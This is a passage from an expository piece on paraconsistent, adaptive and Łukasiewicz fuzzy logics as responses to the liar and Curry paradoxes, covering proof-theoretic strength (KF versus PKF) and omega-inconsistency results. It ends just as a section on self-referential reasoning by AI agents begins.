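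Some relevant logics, which require the premises of an inference to bear on its conclusion, restrict conditional proof instead. In a version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a model contains normal and non-normal "worlds". "If A then B" is true in a normal world exactly when B is true in every world where A is true. In a non-normal world, the conditional follows different rules, so A and "if A then B" can both be true there without B being true.

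Contraction fails in a model with just two worlds, one normal and one non-normal. A is not true in the normal world, while in the non-normal world A and "if A then B" are true but B is not. "If A, then if A then B" is true in the normal world, because "if A then B" is true in the only world where A is. But "if A then B" is not true in the normal world, because A is true in the non-normal world and B is not. Modus ponens remains valid, because it holds in normal worlds and validity in this logic depends only on those.

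A reasoner with this conditional can use a fact any number of times, but it can't always infer "if A then B" from a proof of B from A. It also can't assert modus ponens as a general conditional, "If A and (if A then B), then B". Line 2 of Curry's argument makes "if C then 1 = 0" interchangeable with C, so this principle would yield "If C and C, then 1 = 0", and the rest of the argument would then prove 1 = 0.

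Many logics called relevant are still strong enough to make a theory of truth trivial. Bacon (2011) points out in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency* that the standard relevant logic includes contraction, and that weaker principles, such as one that reduces three uses of an assumption to two, also cause triviality. Theories of truth that avoid these problems, including Priest's, use conditionals much weaker than the one in Łukasiewicz logic.

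### Assuming consistency until a conflict appears

A new conditional does not solve the pump problem, which involves only "or" and "not". Priest solves it by treating consistency as the default. His minimally inconsistent LP keeps LP's truth values but tests an argument only against models with no more gluts than the premises require, as Restall (2016) explains in *On Priest on Nonmonotonic and Inductive Logic*. A model that makes the premises designated counts if no other such model gives b to only a proper subset of the basic sentences that have b in the first.

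When the leak shows that the fault is in the pump or the valve, and the test clears the pump, the records don't require any gluts, so only classical assignments count and the program can infer that the fault is in the valve. If the sensor's report is also on record, "The fault is in the pump" has to be b, and the program can no longer infer that the fault is in the valve. Plain LP could not distinguish these two cases. The program could still make the same kind of inference about an unrelated motor and switch, because the contradiction about the pump gives no reason to assign b to sentences about them.

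Minimally inconsistent LP recovers every classical inference from consistent premises, and Priest proved that it makes a theory trivial only if plain LP does. However, the logic is nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can invalidate a conclusion. For example, the program could order a new valve and then lose its reason for the order when the sensor's report arrives.

Critics also object that the logic does not preserve truth. If the sentence about the pump is both true and false, both original records can be true even though the valve is fine. Priest replied that this requirement is too strict because no nonmonotonic logic can preserve truth, but Restall shows that some do. Priest still has a weaker but reasonable defense, that the default is usually right because contradictions are rare.

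Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, apply the same idea to the steps of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five premises, which fit the pump as follows:

- The alarm is on.
- The alarm is not on, or the bearing is worn.
- The bearing is not worn, or the fault is in the pump.
- The fault is not in the pump.
- The fault is in the pump or the valve.

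The program first infers "The fault is in the valve" from the last two records, assuming that there is no contradiction about the pump. It then works through the first three records and infers that the bearing is worn and that the fault is in the pump, which contradicts the fourth record. It therefore withdraws its conclusion about the valve, even though it has received no new information.

An adaptive logic has some rules that always apply and others, such as disjunctive syllogism, that apply only in the absence of specified "abnormalities", usually contradictions. It also has a strategy for deciding which conclusions to withdraw. The example needs such a strategy because we can conclude from the records only that there is a contradiction about the alarm, the bearing or the pump. The inferences that led back to the pump also depended on consistency, so they are no safer than the inference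 to the valve.

These defaults can take a lot of computation. With n basic sentences, LP has 3ⁿ assignments, or 59,049 for ten sentences, and minimally inconsistent LP also requires comparing them with one another. That task is finite, but in a language with "every" and "some", there may be no procedure that eventually confirms every valid inference. A program could then reach a correct conclusion without ever being able to confirm that no later step will overturn it.

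*Multiple-Conclusion LP and Default Classicality* (Beall, 2011) avoids withdrawals by allowing an argument to have several conclusions, at least one of which must be designated if the premises are. The two original records then imply that either the fault is in the valve, or it is both in the pump and not in the pump. This result never has to be withdrawn, but the logic doesn't determine which of the two conclusions to accept. A person or another program has to reject the contradiction.

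### Stating that a sentence is consistent

Logics of formal inconsistency, which grew out of Newton da Costa's work in Brazil, add a symbol ∘ to the language, where ∘A means "A is consistent". In these logics, A and "not A" do not entail every sentence, but A, "not A" and ∘A together do. If the program also has a record that "The fault is in the pump" is consistent, it can infer that the fault is in the valve.

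This approach can recover any classical inference if the program has enough consistency statements. The program need not mark every compound sentence separately, because a compound of consistent sentences is itself consistent. Conclusions also stay in place when new information arrives. However, somebody has to decide which sentences are consistent. If they wrongly mark the pump's record as consistent and the sensor's report then contradicts it, every sentence follows, as in classical logic.

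The operator works much better for unreliable records than for the liar. If we add it to LP, we can define "A is just false" as "not A, and A is consistent", and the sentence "This sentence is just false" then makes a theory of truth trivial. Da Costa's own system C₁ also has the classical rules for "if", including modus ponens and contraction, so Curry's paradox makes it trivial as soon as it has a truth predicate that obeys the T-schema.

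### The cost in proofs about numbers

People who would restrict classical logic only for sentences containing "true" often say that mathematics will not be affected. Logicians have tested this by writing Kripke's theory of truth as two sets of axioms. Kripke–Feferman (KF) uses classical logic, while partial Kripke–Feferman (PKF) uses a nonclassical logic in which "A is true" and A are interchangeable. Both include the standard axioms of arithmetic and rules such as "'A and B' is true if and only if A is true and B is true". On the ordinary natural numbers, both theories allow the same sets of sentences to count as true, namely Kripke's fixed points.

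*Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Halbach and Horsten, 2006) shows that the usual version of KF proves both the liar sentence and that the liar sentence is not true. William Reinhardt had suggested treating KF as a tool and keeping only the sentences that KF proves are true. He conjectured that a nonclassical theory could prove all of these sentences directly. Halbach and Horsten constructed a nonclassical theory, PKF, and refuted the conjecture by showing that PKF proves far fewer of them.

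Logicians measure this difference by how far each theory can extend mathematical induction. Ordinary induction is the rule that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Ordinals continue the counting numbers into the infinite. After all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Much later come ω², ω³ and, after all the finite powers, ω^ω. Taller towers of exponents follow, and ε₀ is the first ordinal beyond all the finite towers. Induction up to a given ordinal is the rule that if each smaller ordinal has a property whenever all the ordinals before it do, then every smaller ordinal has it.

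Halbach and Nicolai, in *On the costs of nonclassical logic*, give these limits:

| What the theory can do | PKF | KF |
|---|---|---|
| Prove induction for sentences that may contain "true" | up to any ordinal below ω^ω | up to any ordinal below ε₀ |
| Reproduce levels of Tarski's hierarchy of truth predicates | below ω^ω | below ε₀ |
| Prove induction for sentences of pure arithmetic | up to any ordinal below φ_ω(0) | up to any ordinal below φ_ε₀(0) |

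The symbols in the last row name much larger ordinals. φ₁(0) is ε₀, and each increase in the subscript jumps to an ordinal that no repetition of the previous kind of jump can reach from below. φ_ω(0) comes after all the jumps with finite subscripts, while φ_ε₀(0) comes after the jumps for every ordinal below ε₀. Both are far above ε₀, the limit for standard arithmetic without a truth predicate. PKF is therefore stronger than standard arithmetic but gains much less from its truth predicate than KF does. KF proves purely arithmetical statements that PKF cannot, including the statement that PKF is consistent.

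Halbach and Nicolai traced the gap to induction. When both theories allow induction only for sentences without "true", the weakened PKF proves exactly the sentences that the weakened KF proves to be true, so PKF's rules for truth do not cause the gap. It comes from combining induction with a logic that lacks a good conditional. Gerhard Gentzen's classical method for reaching larger ordinals applies induction to statements of the form "If the property holds up to this point, it holds up to a much later one". PKF cannot reason with such statements in the usual way when the property involves truth.

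They conclude that restricting logic for "true" "hits mathematical reasoning at its heart", since mathematicians apply induction to any subject without asking for a new justification. They admit that this won't persuade someone who thinks classical logic is wrong about truth, and that they have examined only one pair of theories. The result matters more for some reasoners than for others. A maintenance program would need disjunctive syllogism from the start, but would probably never need induction up to ω^ω. But the gap is a serious objection to PKF as a standard for an ideal reasoner, which should be able to derive everything its principles support. Halbach and Horsten nevertheless preferred PKF as a theory of truth because it does not assert the liar sentence. By 2023 it seemed "little loved, even by its creators" (Rumfitt 2023).

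Hartry Field, who defends nonclassical theories of truth, accepts that the missing strength matters. In *The Power of Naive Truth* (Field, 2020), he considers the reply that set theory already provides all the mathematics anyone needs. He finds it unsatisfying because he sees value in adding a truth predicate to a theory and working out what follows, and existing nonclassical theories of truth yield far less this way than he thinks they should. Theories that use logics with truth-value gaps have this problem, and theories based on LP have it too because they restrict modus ponens.

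Field's remedy is a new predicate, "strongly classical", which itself obeys classical logic. "True and strongly classical" then behaves like KF's truth predicate, while plain "true" keeps its equivalence with the sentence it applies to. The resulting theory can reproduce everything in KF, and Field says the approach can easily be adapted to LP. Like a consistency operator, the new predicate marks out a region where classical reasoning is safe. A liar sentence that uses the predicate, "This sentence is not both true and strongly classical", comes out true but not strongly classical. Field does not claim that the notion is very clear in advance, and he gives it only the properties he needs. He also concedes that reasoning outside the classical region remains difficult. Solomon Feferman, the logician behind KF, had complained that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on"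 in such logics.

In *Nonclassical truth with classical strength*, Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico Fernandez (2020) instead add a better conditional. They use HYPE, a logic by Hannes Leitgeb that extends First Degree Entailment with a conditional much like that of intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle. This conditional lets them carry out Gentzen's argument, and their theory is exactly as strong as KF. But "A is true" and A are interchangeable only if A does not contain the new conditional. The conditional obeys both modus ponens and contraction, so without this restriction Curry's paradox would make the theory trivial.

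## Giving the liar a degree of truth

The liar sentence needs a value that "not" leaves unchanged, and in LP that value is "both". Fuzzy logic uses the number 0.5 instead. If "not A" always has the value 1 minus that of A, a sentence with the value 0.5 has the same value as its negation. *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* (Vezerides and Kehagias, 2018) traces this solution to Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic.

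It is easy to find a consistent truth value for a single sentence like the liar, but a language with arithmetic and a truth predicate has infinitely many sentences. Łukasiewicz logic, the fuzzy logic that logicians have studied most closely in connection with the liar, can give consistent values to any finite set of them, but not to all of them at once if the language is about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

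### The Łukasiewicz connectives

Jan Łukasiewicz began with three values, because he thought that some sentences about the future are not yet either true or false. He made "if A then B" true when A and B are both undecided. Smith could find no clear explanation for this choice, but notes that without it the logic would have no logical truths at all, not even "If A, then A". The version with degrees of truth keeps this feature and allows every number from 0 to 1. With a and b as the values of A and B, the rules are:

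| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B (weak) | the smaller of a and b |
| A and B (strong) | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| A or B (weak) | the larger of a and b |
| A or B (strong) | a + b, or 1 if that is more than 1 |
| if A then B | 1 if a is no higher than b, otherwise 1 − a + b |
| A if and only if B | 1 minus the difference between a and b |
| every x is F | the highest number that does not exceed the value of "x is F" for any x |
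| some x is F | the lowest number that is at least the value of "x is F" for every x |

Only the value 1 is designated, so an argument is valid when it never leads from fully true premises to a conclusion that is less than fully true.

Strong "and" adds up how far its parts fall short of full truth. If A has the value 0.9 and B has the value 0.8, they fall short by 0.1 and 0.2, so "A and B" falls short by 0.3 and has the value 0.7. Weak "and" gives 0.8, the lower of the two values. Weak "A and A" has the same value as A, while strong "A and A" falls short by twice as much. Using a half-true assumption twice is therefore not the same as using it once, which is why the logic lacks contraction, the rule that Curry's paradox depends on.

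Modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism, which LP gives up, are both valid here. If A and "if A then B" are both fully true, then a is 1 and b is at least a, so b is also 1. If "not A" is fully true, then a is 0, and "A or B" can be fully true only if b is 1. A maintenance program that uses this logic can therefore infer that the fault is in the valve from "The fault is in the pump or the valve" and "The fault is not in the pump".

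### Solving for the liar and a stronger liar

The value l of the liar sentence L must equal 1 − l, so l is 0.5. The instance of the T-schema for L is still fully true, because "A if and only if B" has the value 1 whenever A and B have the same value.

The liar argument then fails at the step that uses excluded middle. With weak "or", "L is true or L is not true" has the value 0.5. With strong "or" it has the value 1, but reasoning by cases from it is invalid, because a strong "or" sentence can be fully true when neither of its parts is. The version of the argument without excluded middle fails too. "If L, then not L" is fully true, but "not L" is only half true, so a sentence that implies its own negation need not be false.

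A stronger liar, S, is the sentence "It is not the case that S is true or S is true", with a strong "or" that adds the values of its two parts, up to a maximum of 1. If the value s of S were 0.5 or more, the "or" sentence would be fully true and S would be fully false, which is impossible. So s is less than 0.5 and equals 1 − 2s, which gives one third. A logic with only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 has no value for S.

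Longer versions work the same way. If the "or" sentence contains k copies of "this sentence is true", the solution is 1/(k + 1), so nine copies give 0.1 and 99 give 0.01.

### Why every finite set of sentences has a solution

A graph shows why the method works for any single sentence. The horizontal axis is a guess at the sentence's value, and the vertical axis is the value the rules then give it. A guess is consistent when the two are equal, which puts the point on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The formulas for the connectives are continuous, so a small change in the guess never makes the result jump. The graph is therefore an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, and it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

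Several sentences that mention each other need one equation each. Vezerides and Kehagias treat such a collection as a system of equations in which the value of each sentence is a function of all the values. A list of n guesses is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and the rules move each point in the cube to another point in it. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that any continuous movement of this kind leaves at least one point where it was. That point is a consistent set of values. (Theories of probabilistic self-reference, which are about degrees of belief, rely on similar theorems.)

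Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, applied Brouwer's theorem to a language with arithmetic. Clemens (2008), in *Minutes*, of a university logic seminar, records the steps:

1. Choose any finite list of instances of the T-schema, and keep the ordinary numbers.
2. Give "A is true" an unknown value for each sentence A on the list, and the value 0 for every other sentence.
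3. The values of the listed sentences then depend continuously on the unknowns, even if the sentences contain "every" or "some".
4. By Brouwer's theorem, some choice of the unknowns gives each listed sentence A the same value as "A is true".

Since any proof uses only finitely many instances of the T-schema, no proof from arithmetic and the whole schema can end in a contradiction, whereas in classical logic a single instance is enough to produce a contradiction.

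### Three speakers who talk about each other

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution, but not that there is only one or that it is the one we want. Suppose that three people each make a statement:

- A says that B's statement is true.
- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's statement is true.

This is not a paradox. A and B must agree, so C's statement contradicts itself and is false. That makes B's statement true, and A's too.

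With degrees of truth, the equations are a = b and b = 1 − c, and c is the value of "not A and B". The result depends on which "and" C uses:

| Logic | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | true | true | false |
| Łukasiewicz, weak "and" | any x from 0.5 to 1 | x | 1 − x |
| Łukasiewicz, strong "and" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With weak "and", c is the smaller of 1 − x and x. The second equation requires c to be 1 − x, so x must be at least 0.5. All three statements could be half true, for instance, or A and B could have the value 0.8 and C the value 0.2. With strong "and", c is (1 − x) + x − 1, which is 0 for any x, so a and b must both be 1.

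The difference arises because weak "A and not A" can have a value as high as 0.5, whereas strong "A and not A" always has the value 0. Weak "and" therefore adds solutions to a puzzle that classical logic solves completely. Vezerides and Kehagias prove that with the weak connectives, giving every sentence the value 0.5 is always consistent if the sentences only call each other true or false. A program that always chose this solution would avoid paradoxes but never discover that C is wrong.

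Finding a solution can be hard even when there is only one. Suppose a program uses strong "and", starts with 0.5 for all three statements and repeatedly recalculates them from the previous values. After two rounds, the values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. The next three rounds give 1, 1 and 0.5, then 1, 0.5 and 0, and then 0.5, 1 and 0 again, so the values cycle and the program never reaches the solution. Vezerides and Kehagias regard this step-by-step reasoning as one of many algorithms for solving the equations. Patrick Grim and his colleagues, whose work inspired theirs, studied the repeated recalculation and found that some sets of sentences produce chaotic sequences of values.

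### No sentence may say "exactly false"

Brouwer's theorem applies only if every connective is continuous. It does not cover "This sentence has exactly the value 0", where "has exactly the value 0" is fully true of sentences with the value 0 and fully false of all others. If the sentence has the value 0, it is fully true, so its value must be 1. If it has any other value, it is fully false, so its value must be 0. No value is consistent, and adding more values does not help.

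Vezerides and Kehagias allow sentences to mention specific truth values, but they treat the truth of those sentences as a matter of degree. "A has the value 0.3" is fully true if A has that value and becomes less true as A's value moves away from 0.3. "This sentence has the value 0.3" then has the value 0.65, because the value it claims is off by 0.35. "This sentence has the value 0" has the value 0.5, like the ordinary liar.

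LP has a similar restriction, since adding "just false" to it brings back the paradox. In both logics, anyone explaining the theory uses an expression that the theory's own language can't contain. In a discussion below *Infinitesimally False*, a LessWrong post about truth in Łukasiewicz logic, a co-author calls this a real compromise, though a smaller one than many other theories require. A supporter could argue that nothing is ever exactly false and that the number 0 is only part of the mathematical model. The language can also get arbitrarily close to "exactly false", because the stronger liars with many copies of "this sentence is true" have values close to 0.

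### Contradictory premises still entail everything

Łukasiewicz logic prevents the liar from producing a contradiction, but it isn't paraconsistent, so a contradiction from another source still entails every sentence. This inference, called explosion, counts as valid because A and "not A" can never both be fully true.

Suppose a hospital's database contains "The patient was born in May" and "The patient was not born in May", both as plain assertions. A program that reasons with Łukasiewicz logic can then infer that 1 = 0, as in classical logic. Lowering the values of the two records doesn't help much, because the values of A and "not A" always add up to 1, so the database can't record strong evidence for both. First Degree Entailment allows this because it treats truth and falsity separately.

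Another possibility is to designate every value from 0.5 up. Explosion then fails, since A and "not A" can both be 0.5 while B is 0. But modus ponens fails for the same values, because "if A then B" is also 0.5. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 is worse. With 0.9, for example, A and "not A" cannot both reach the threshold, so explosion is valid again. Modus ponens still fails, because A and "if A then B" can both be 0.9 when B is only 0.8.

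### Why a finite number of values is not enough

The stronger liar S shows that three values are too few. In 1954 the logician Moh Shaw-Kwei found a paradox that rules out every finite number of values in Łukasiewicz logic. It uses longer versions of Curry's sentence, such as "If this sentence is true, then if this sentence is true, then 1 = 0".

Suppose the truth values are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and let G be a sentence that repeats "if G is true" n times and ends with "1 = 0".

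- If G has the value 1, each "if" has a fully true first part, so G is as false as "1 = 0". It has the value 0.
- If G has any lower value, it falls short of 1 by at least 1/n. Each repetition adds that shortfall to the value of the whole sentence, and n repetitions add at least 1. G has the value 1.

Neither case is consistent. If all numbers from 0 to 1 are available, the solution is n/(n + 1), which is never a multiple of 1/n. With three values, n is 2 and the solution for G is 2/3, which is not a multiple of 1/2.

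Bacon traces the problem to the weakened forms of contraction that, like contraction itself, make a theory of truth trivial. Every version of the logic with finitely many values validates at least one of these forms, while the version with infinitely many values validates none.

Infinitely many values are harder to interpret than three. Smith observes that Łukasiewicz's original middle value stood for the absence of a truth value. He asks what different degrees of absence could mean, and answers "Frankly I have no idea!" Degrees make more sense for vague words, but it is not obvious that the liar can be two thirds true in the way that someone can be two thirds of the way to being tall. The values could also be a purely mathematical device for proving that a theory of truth is consistent, but then they wouldn't explain what is wrong with the liar.

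### Restall's proof of omega-inconsistency

A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves, for each individual number, that the number has a certain property, and also proves that some number lacks it. This is like being able to prove that one ticket in a lottery wins and also, for any ticket you name, that it loses. With finitely many tickets, you could combine these proofs into a contradiction. With infinitely many, no single proof can cover every ticket separately, so the contradiction can't be derived this way.

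Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, shows that arithmetic in this logic is fully classical, so intermediate values appear only when we add new words such as "true". But adding a truth predicate that obeys the T-schema makes the theory omega-inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence R. Let R₂ be "R and R", with strong "and", let R₃ be "R and R and R", and so on. R says:

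For some number n greater than 1, Rₙ is not true.

R is about infinitely many sentences that contain R, but arithmetic can describe the mechanical procedure that writes down n copies of a sentence, and the diagonal lemma does the rest. The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose that R falls short of full truth by some amount d. Each copy of R adds d to the shortfall, so Rₙ has the value 1 − nd until that reaches 0. If d is 0.01, for example, R₁₀₀ has the value 0.
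2. "R₁₀₀ is not true" is then fully true. So R, which says that some Rₙ is not true, is also fully true. This contradicts the supposition, and the same happens for any d above 0. R must therefore have the value 1.
3. If R has the value 1, joining copies of it with "and" gives 1 again. So R₂ is true, R₃ is true, and likewise for every other number we can name.
4. But R itself is fully true, and it says that some Rₙ is not true.

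If the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the values are inconsistent. Step 3 shows that every Rₙ has the value 1, so R has the value 0, but step 2 requires R to have the value 1.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't prevent this, because "every" can turn infinitely many continuous functions into one that jumps. "Rₙ is true for every n" has the value 1 if R has the value 1, and 0 if R has any lower value. In effect, R amounts to "This sentence is not exactly true". The logic has no connective that means "exactly true", but it can express the idea by combining strong "and", "every" and the truth predicate.

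This does not conflict with the consistency proof of Hájek and his colleagues, which uses only finitely many instances of the T-schema at a time. If a finite list leaves out the instance for some sentence Rₙ, "Rₙ is true" need not have the same value as Rₙ, so that sentence can be the exception that R describes.

### What the theory loses with the ordinary numbers

An omega-inconsistent theory can still be consistent, but its models must contain nonstandard numbers, which come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... and still obey the axioms of arithmetic. The number n for which Rₙ is not true is nonstandard.

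Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, argue that this is a serious defect in a theory of truth. All axiomatic theories of arithmetic have some models with nonstandard numbers, but this theory has only such models, and only because we added the word "true". The theory uses numbers as codes for sentences, so in every model some nonstandard numbers count as sentences even though they don't code any sentence that anyone could write down, and the truth predicate applies to some of them. Barrio and Da Re conclude that the predicate isn't really a truth predicate for the original language.

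One reply is that the theory proves no false statements of pure arithmetic, and that one can add all the truths of arithmetic to it without contradiction. A program that used the theory would therefore never get a sum wrong. Another reply comes from the logician Shunsuke Yatabe, who connects omega-inconsistency with co-induction, a method computer scientists use to define endless objects such as streams of data. He argues that a truth predicate lets us define endless sentences in the same way, so it is natural for the theory to have nonstandard numbers.

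Barrio and Da Re answer the second reply with the example of a sentence that says that it is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on forever. Its definition is as endless as Yatabe's, but a theory can contain it and still be about the ordinary numbers. Endless definitions therefore don't explain the problem on their own.

LP is also omega-inconsistent when it has a truth predicate, but Da Ré (2018), in *Inconsistency, Paraconsistency and ω-Inconsistency*, shows that it can still be interpreted using only the ordinary numbers. The claims that the liar is true, that "The liar is true" is true, and so on all have the value "both", and so does the claim that all of them are true. Each claim therefore holds in LP, and so does the claim that not all of them are true. No extra number is needed as the exception, because every claim in the series is already both true and false. Omega-inconsistency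 adds little for someone who already accepts contradictions, but it is a much more serious problem for a theory whose main advantage is that it avoids them.

### General laws of truth make the theory inconsistent

Hájek and his colleagues also found that a few more natural principles produce an outright contradiction. The assumptions are:

- the axioms of arithmetic, with induction for sentences that may contain "true";
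- the T-schema for every sentence;
- the general law that, for every sentence A, "not A" is true if and only if A is not true;
- the general law that, for all sentences A and B, "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true, with strong "and" in both places.

The two laws seem harmless, because the theory can already prove each of their instances. For any sentence A, "not A is true" has the same value as "not A", which has the same value as "A is not true". Each law adds the assumption, as a single claim, that it holds for all sentences.

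Hájek and his colleagues use a sentence about copies of its own negation, but Restall's sentence R shows how the contradiction arises. R follows from the theory, so R is true. Since Rₙ₊₁ is "Rₙ and R", the general law for "and" implies that if Rₙ is true, so is Rₙ₊₁. By induction, Rₙ is true for every n. But R says that some Rₙ is not true. Without the general law, the theory can prove separately that R₂ is true, that R₃ is true and so on, but with the law and induction it can prove this for every n at once.

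Smith suggests that a defender of the logic could refuse to use "true" in induction, arguing that "true" does not stand for a genuine property. This removes the contradiction, but Restall's result remains, and Halbach and Nicolai regard this kind of restriction on induction as damaging to mathematical reasoning. The other option is to give up the general laws. A reasoner could then confirm for each sentence it examines that negation reverses truth, but could never assert this about all sentences.

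The problem also affects set theories. Yatabe's *Comprehension contradicts to the induction within Łukasiewicz predicate logic* gives a short proof that, in this logic, a set theory in which every property defines a set is contradictory if it has full induction. *A Note On Hájek, Paris And Shepherdson's Theorem* (2005) uses a generalization of Shaw-Kwei's paradox to show that the natural numbers in such a set theory must include a nonstandard one.

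### Bacon's diagnosis

Restall's proof depends on how Łukasiewicz logic assigns values. Bacon looked for the rule of inference behind it and found that only one distinctive rule is needed:

From "If A, then some x is F", infer "There is some x such that, if A, then x is F".

The rule is valid in classical logic. For example, if the premise is "if the alarm rang, somebody set it off", it follows that there is somebody who set it off if it rang. With degrees of truth, suppose that A has the value 0.5 and that "x is F" has the values 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on for different things. "Some x is F" then has the value 0.5, so the premise "if A, then some x is F" is fully true. "If A, then x is F" has the values 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The conclusion "for some x, if A, then x is F" has the value 1, because 1 is the lowest value at least as high as all of these, but "if A, then x is F" isn't fully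 true of any particular thing.

Bacon applies the rule to an endless version of Shaw-Kwei's sentence. G is now the sentence "For some n, Gₙ is true", where G₀ is "If G, then 1 = 0", G₁ is "If G, then G₀", G₂ is "If G, then G₁", and so on.

1. If G, then for some n, Gₙ is true. (the choice of G)
2. For some n, if G, then Gₙ is true. (the rule about "some")
3. For some n, Gₙ₊₁ is true. (because "If G, then Gₙ" is Gₙ₊₁)
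4. For some n, Gₙ is true. (because n + 1 is also a number)
5. G. (the choice of G)

So the theory proves G, and therefore proves that some Gₙ is true. But no particular Gₙ can be true. For example, G₂ is the sentence "If G, then if G, then if G, then 1 = 0". Together with G, it yields 1 = 0 after three uses of modus ponens.

Any theory of truth with this rule, modus ponens and a few basic principles is therefore omega-inconsistent, whatever truth values it uses. In the usual axioms for Łukasiewicz logic, the rule follows from two principles together. The first is that of any two sentences, at least one implies the other, which reflects that the truth values lie on a line. The second is double negation, by which "not not A" implies A. Bacon showed that dropping either principle removes the rule, but he did not show that the resulting logics can have a truth predicate and keep the ordinary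 numbers.

Changing the meaning of "some" also avoids the rule but creates a worse problem. In *IKTω and Łukasiewicz-Models*, Fjellstad and Olsen (2020) examined a version in which "some" adds up the values of all its instances, like an infinitely long strong "or". Consider the sentence "It is not the case that, for some number x, this sentence is true", where x has no effect on the claim. If the sentence has any value above 0, adding that value infinitely often gives 1, so the sentence must have the value 0. If it has the value 0, the sum is 0, so it must have the value 1. No value is consistent, and the contradiction arises even without arithmetic.

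### Field's more complicated theory

In his 2008 book *Saving Truth from Paradox*, Hartry Field called Łukasiewicz logic "in some ways the most successful theory" he had discussed so far, as long as the language lacks the quantifiers "every" and "some". The logic has a reasonable conditional and every instance of the T-schema, and the value of each sentence depends only on the values of its parts. As Smith explains, Field proved that one can add a truth predicate to any quantifier-free language that can name its own sentences and substitute into them. Sentences without "true" keep their classical values.

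A language of this kind, without "every" and "some", can contain the liar and Curry's sentence, but not "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". A truth predicate is useful largely because it lets us make such general claims. But reasoning without "every" and "some" is much easier for a computer. An algorithm can decide whether a sentence without them is valid in Łukasiewicz logic. When they are included, no program can even list all the valid sentences, according to *The Complexity of Fuzzy Logic* (Goldstern, 1997). In classical logic with "every" and "some", a program can list all the valid sentences, although no program can decide whether any given sentence is valid.

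Field wanted a theory for the full language, so he gave up the Łukasiewicz conditional. His own theory uses three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, and goes through a long series of stages. At each stage, the conditionals have fixed values and Kripke's construction gives values to the sentences with "true". The conditionals then change as follows:

- At the first stage, every conditional has the value 0.5.
- At the next stage, "if A then B" has the value 1 if A's previous value was no higher than B's, and 0 if it was higher. The same rule applies at every stage that comes directly after another.
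- At a stage that comes after infinitely many others, with none directly before it, the conditional has the value 1 if A's value was no higher than B's from some point on, and 0 if it was higher from some point on. Otherwise it has the value 0.5.

A sentence is finally true if its value eventually stays at 1, finally false if it eventually stays at 0, and in between if it does neither. Curry's sentence C, "If C is true, then 1 = 0", starts at 0.5. Its next value is 0, because 0.5 is higher than the value of "1 = 0". After that it alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so its final value is 0.5. The liar, L, contains no conditional and has the value 0.5 throughout.

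The theory has modus ponens and the whole T-schema, and Barrio and Da Re point out that it keeps the ordinary numbers. But its conditional is harder to understand and, as Bacon notes, much weaker than the Łukasiewicz conditional. The final value of a conditional no longer depends only on the final values of its parts. For example, C and L both have the final value 0.5, but "If L, then L" is finally true while "If C, then L" is not, because C's value keeps moving above and below L's. Working out a conditional therefore requires the values of its parts at every stage, and there are more stages than any computer could go through.

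### Values infinitely close to 1

*Infinitesimally False*, by Abram Demski and a co-author, argues that Field abandoned Łukasiewicz logic too soon. When a paradox showed that three truth values were too few, logicians added more, and the paper proposes doing the same for Restall's sentence, R. It uses infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. If R falls short of full truth by an infinitesimal, joining even a million copies of R still leaves a value infinitely close to 1, so the first step of Restall's proof fails.

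Infinitesimals cause a problem for "every" and "some", because an infinite set of values may no longer have a highest number below it or a lowest number above it. The post therefore uses a number N from nonstandard analysis, a version of calculus with infinitesimals. N is larger than every ordinary number but otherwise behaves like one. "Every" means the lowest value among the first N cases, and "some" means the highest. If R falls short of 1 by d, the lowest value among the Rₙ is that of R_N, which is 1 − Nd. The value of R is 1 minus that, which is Nd. It is also 1 − d, so d is 1/(N + 1), and R is infinitely close to being true.

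Demski and his co-author are not sure that arithmetic still works after this change. If "every" covers only N cases, the axioms that define addition apply to at most N numbers, whereas ordinary arithmetic has no largest number. They also suspect they may have produced a series of theories, each able to define truth only for smaller ones, which would bring back a version of Tarski's hierarchy.

Bacon's argument is a good reason to take this doubt seriously. Yatabe notes that the rule about "some" holds whenever the values form a single line and the connectives follow the Łukasiewicz pattern, even if some values are infinitesimal. New values alone therefore can't block Bacon's proof. The limit on "some" blocks it, because the step from "For some n, Gₙ₊₁ is true" to "For some n, Gₙ is true" requires every number to have a successor, and the last number covered by the quantifiers has none. If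 Demski and his co-author restored that principle and kept the other rules, the omega-inconsistency would return.

In a later post, *market truth*, Demski uses the idea in a setting where N can be an ordinary number. The market prices only finitely many sentences on any given day, so consistent prices always exist. Demski is not sure whether to endorse the resulting theory of truth. Restall's sentence shows one reason for caution. A system that considers finitely many sentences at a time can always give them consistent degrees of truth, even if those degrees approach a value that the full sentence cannot have. If R is only about the copies up to R₁₀, its value is 10/11, and if it is about the copies up to R₁₀₀₀, its value is 1000/1001. As the limit rises, the value approaches 1, which is not a consistent value for the sentence about all the copies.

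## Agents that reason about their own proofs and beliefs

An agent that checks its own reasoning has to describe what it can prove or how confident it is, and sentences about proof and confidence can refer to themselves. This can happen even if the agent's language has no truth predicate and so cannot form the liar sentence. Researchers who study AI agents that build their own successors were working on this problem by 2013. One proposed remedy uses the paraconsistent logic LP. A better-developed one keeps every sentence true or false and assigns the intermediate value to the agent's confidence instead.

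### Löb's theorem

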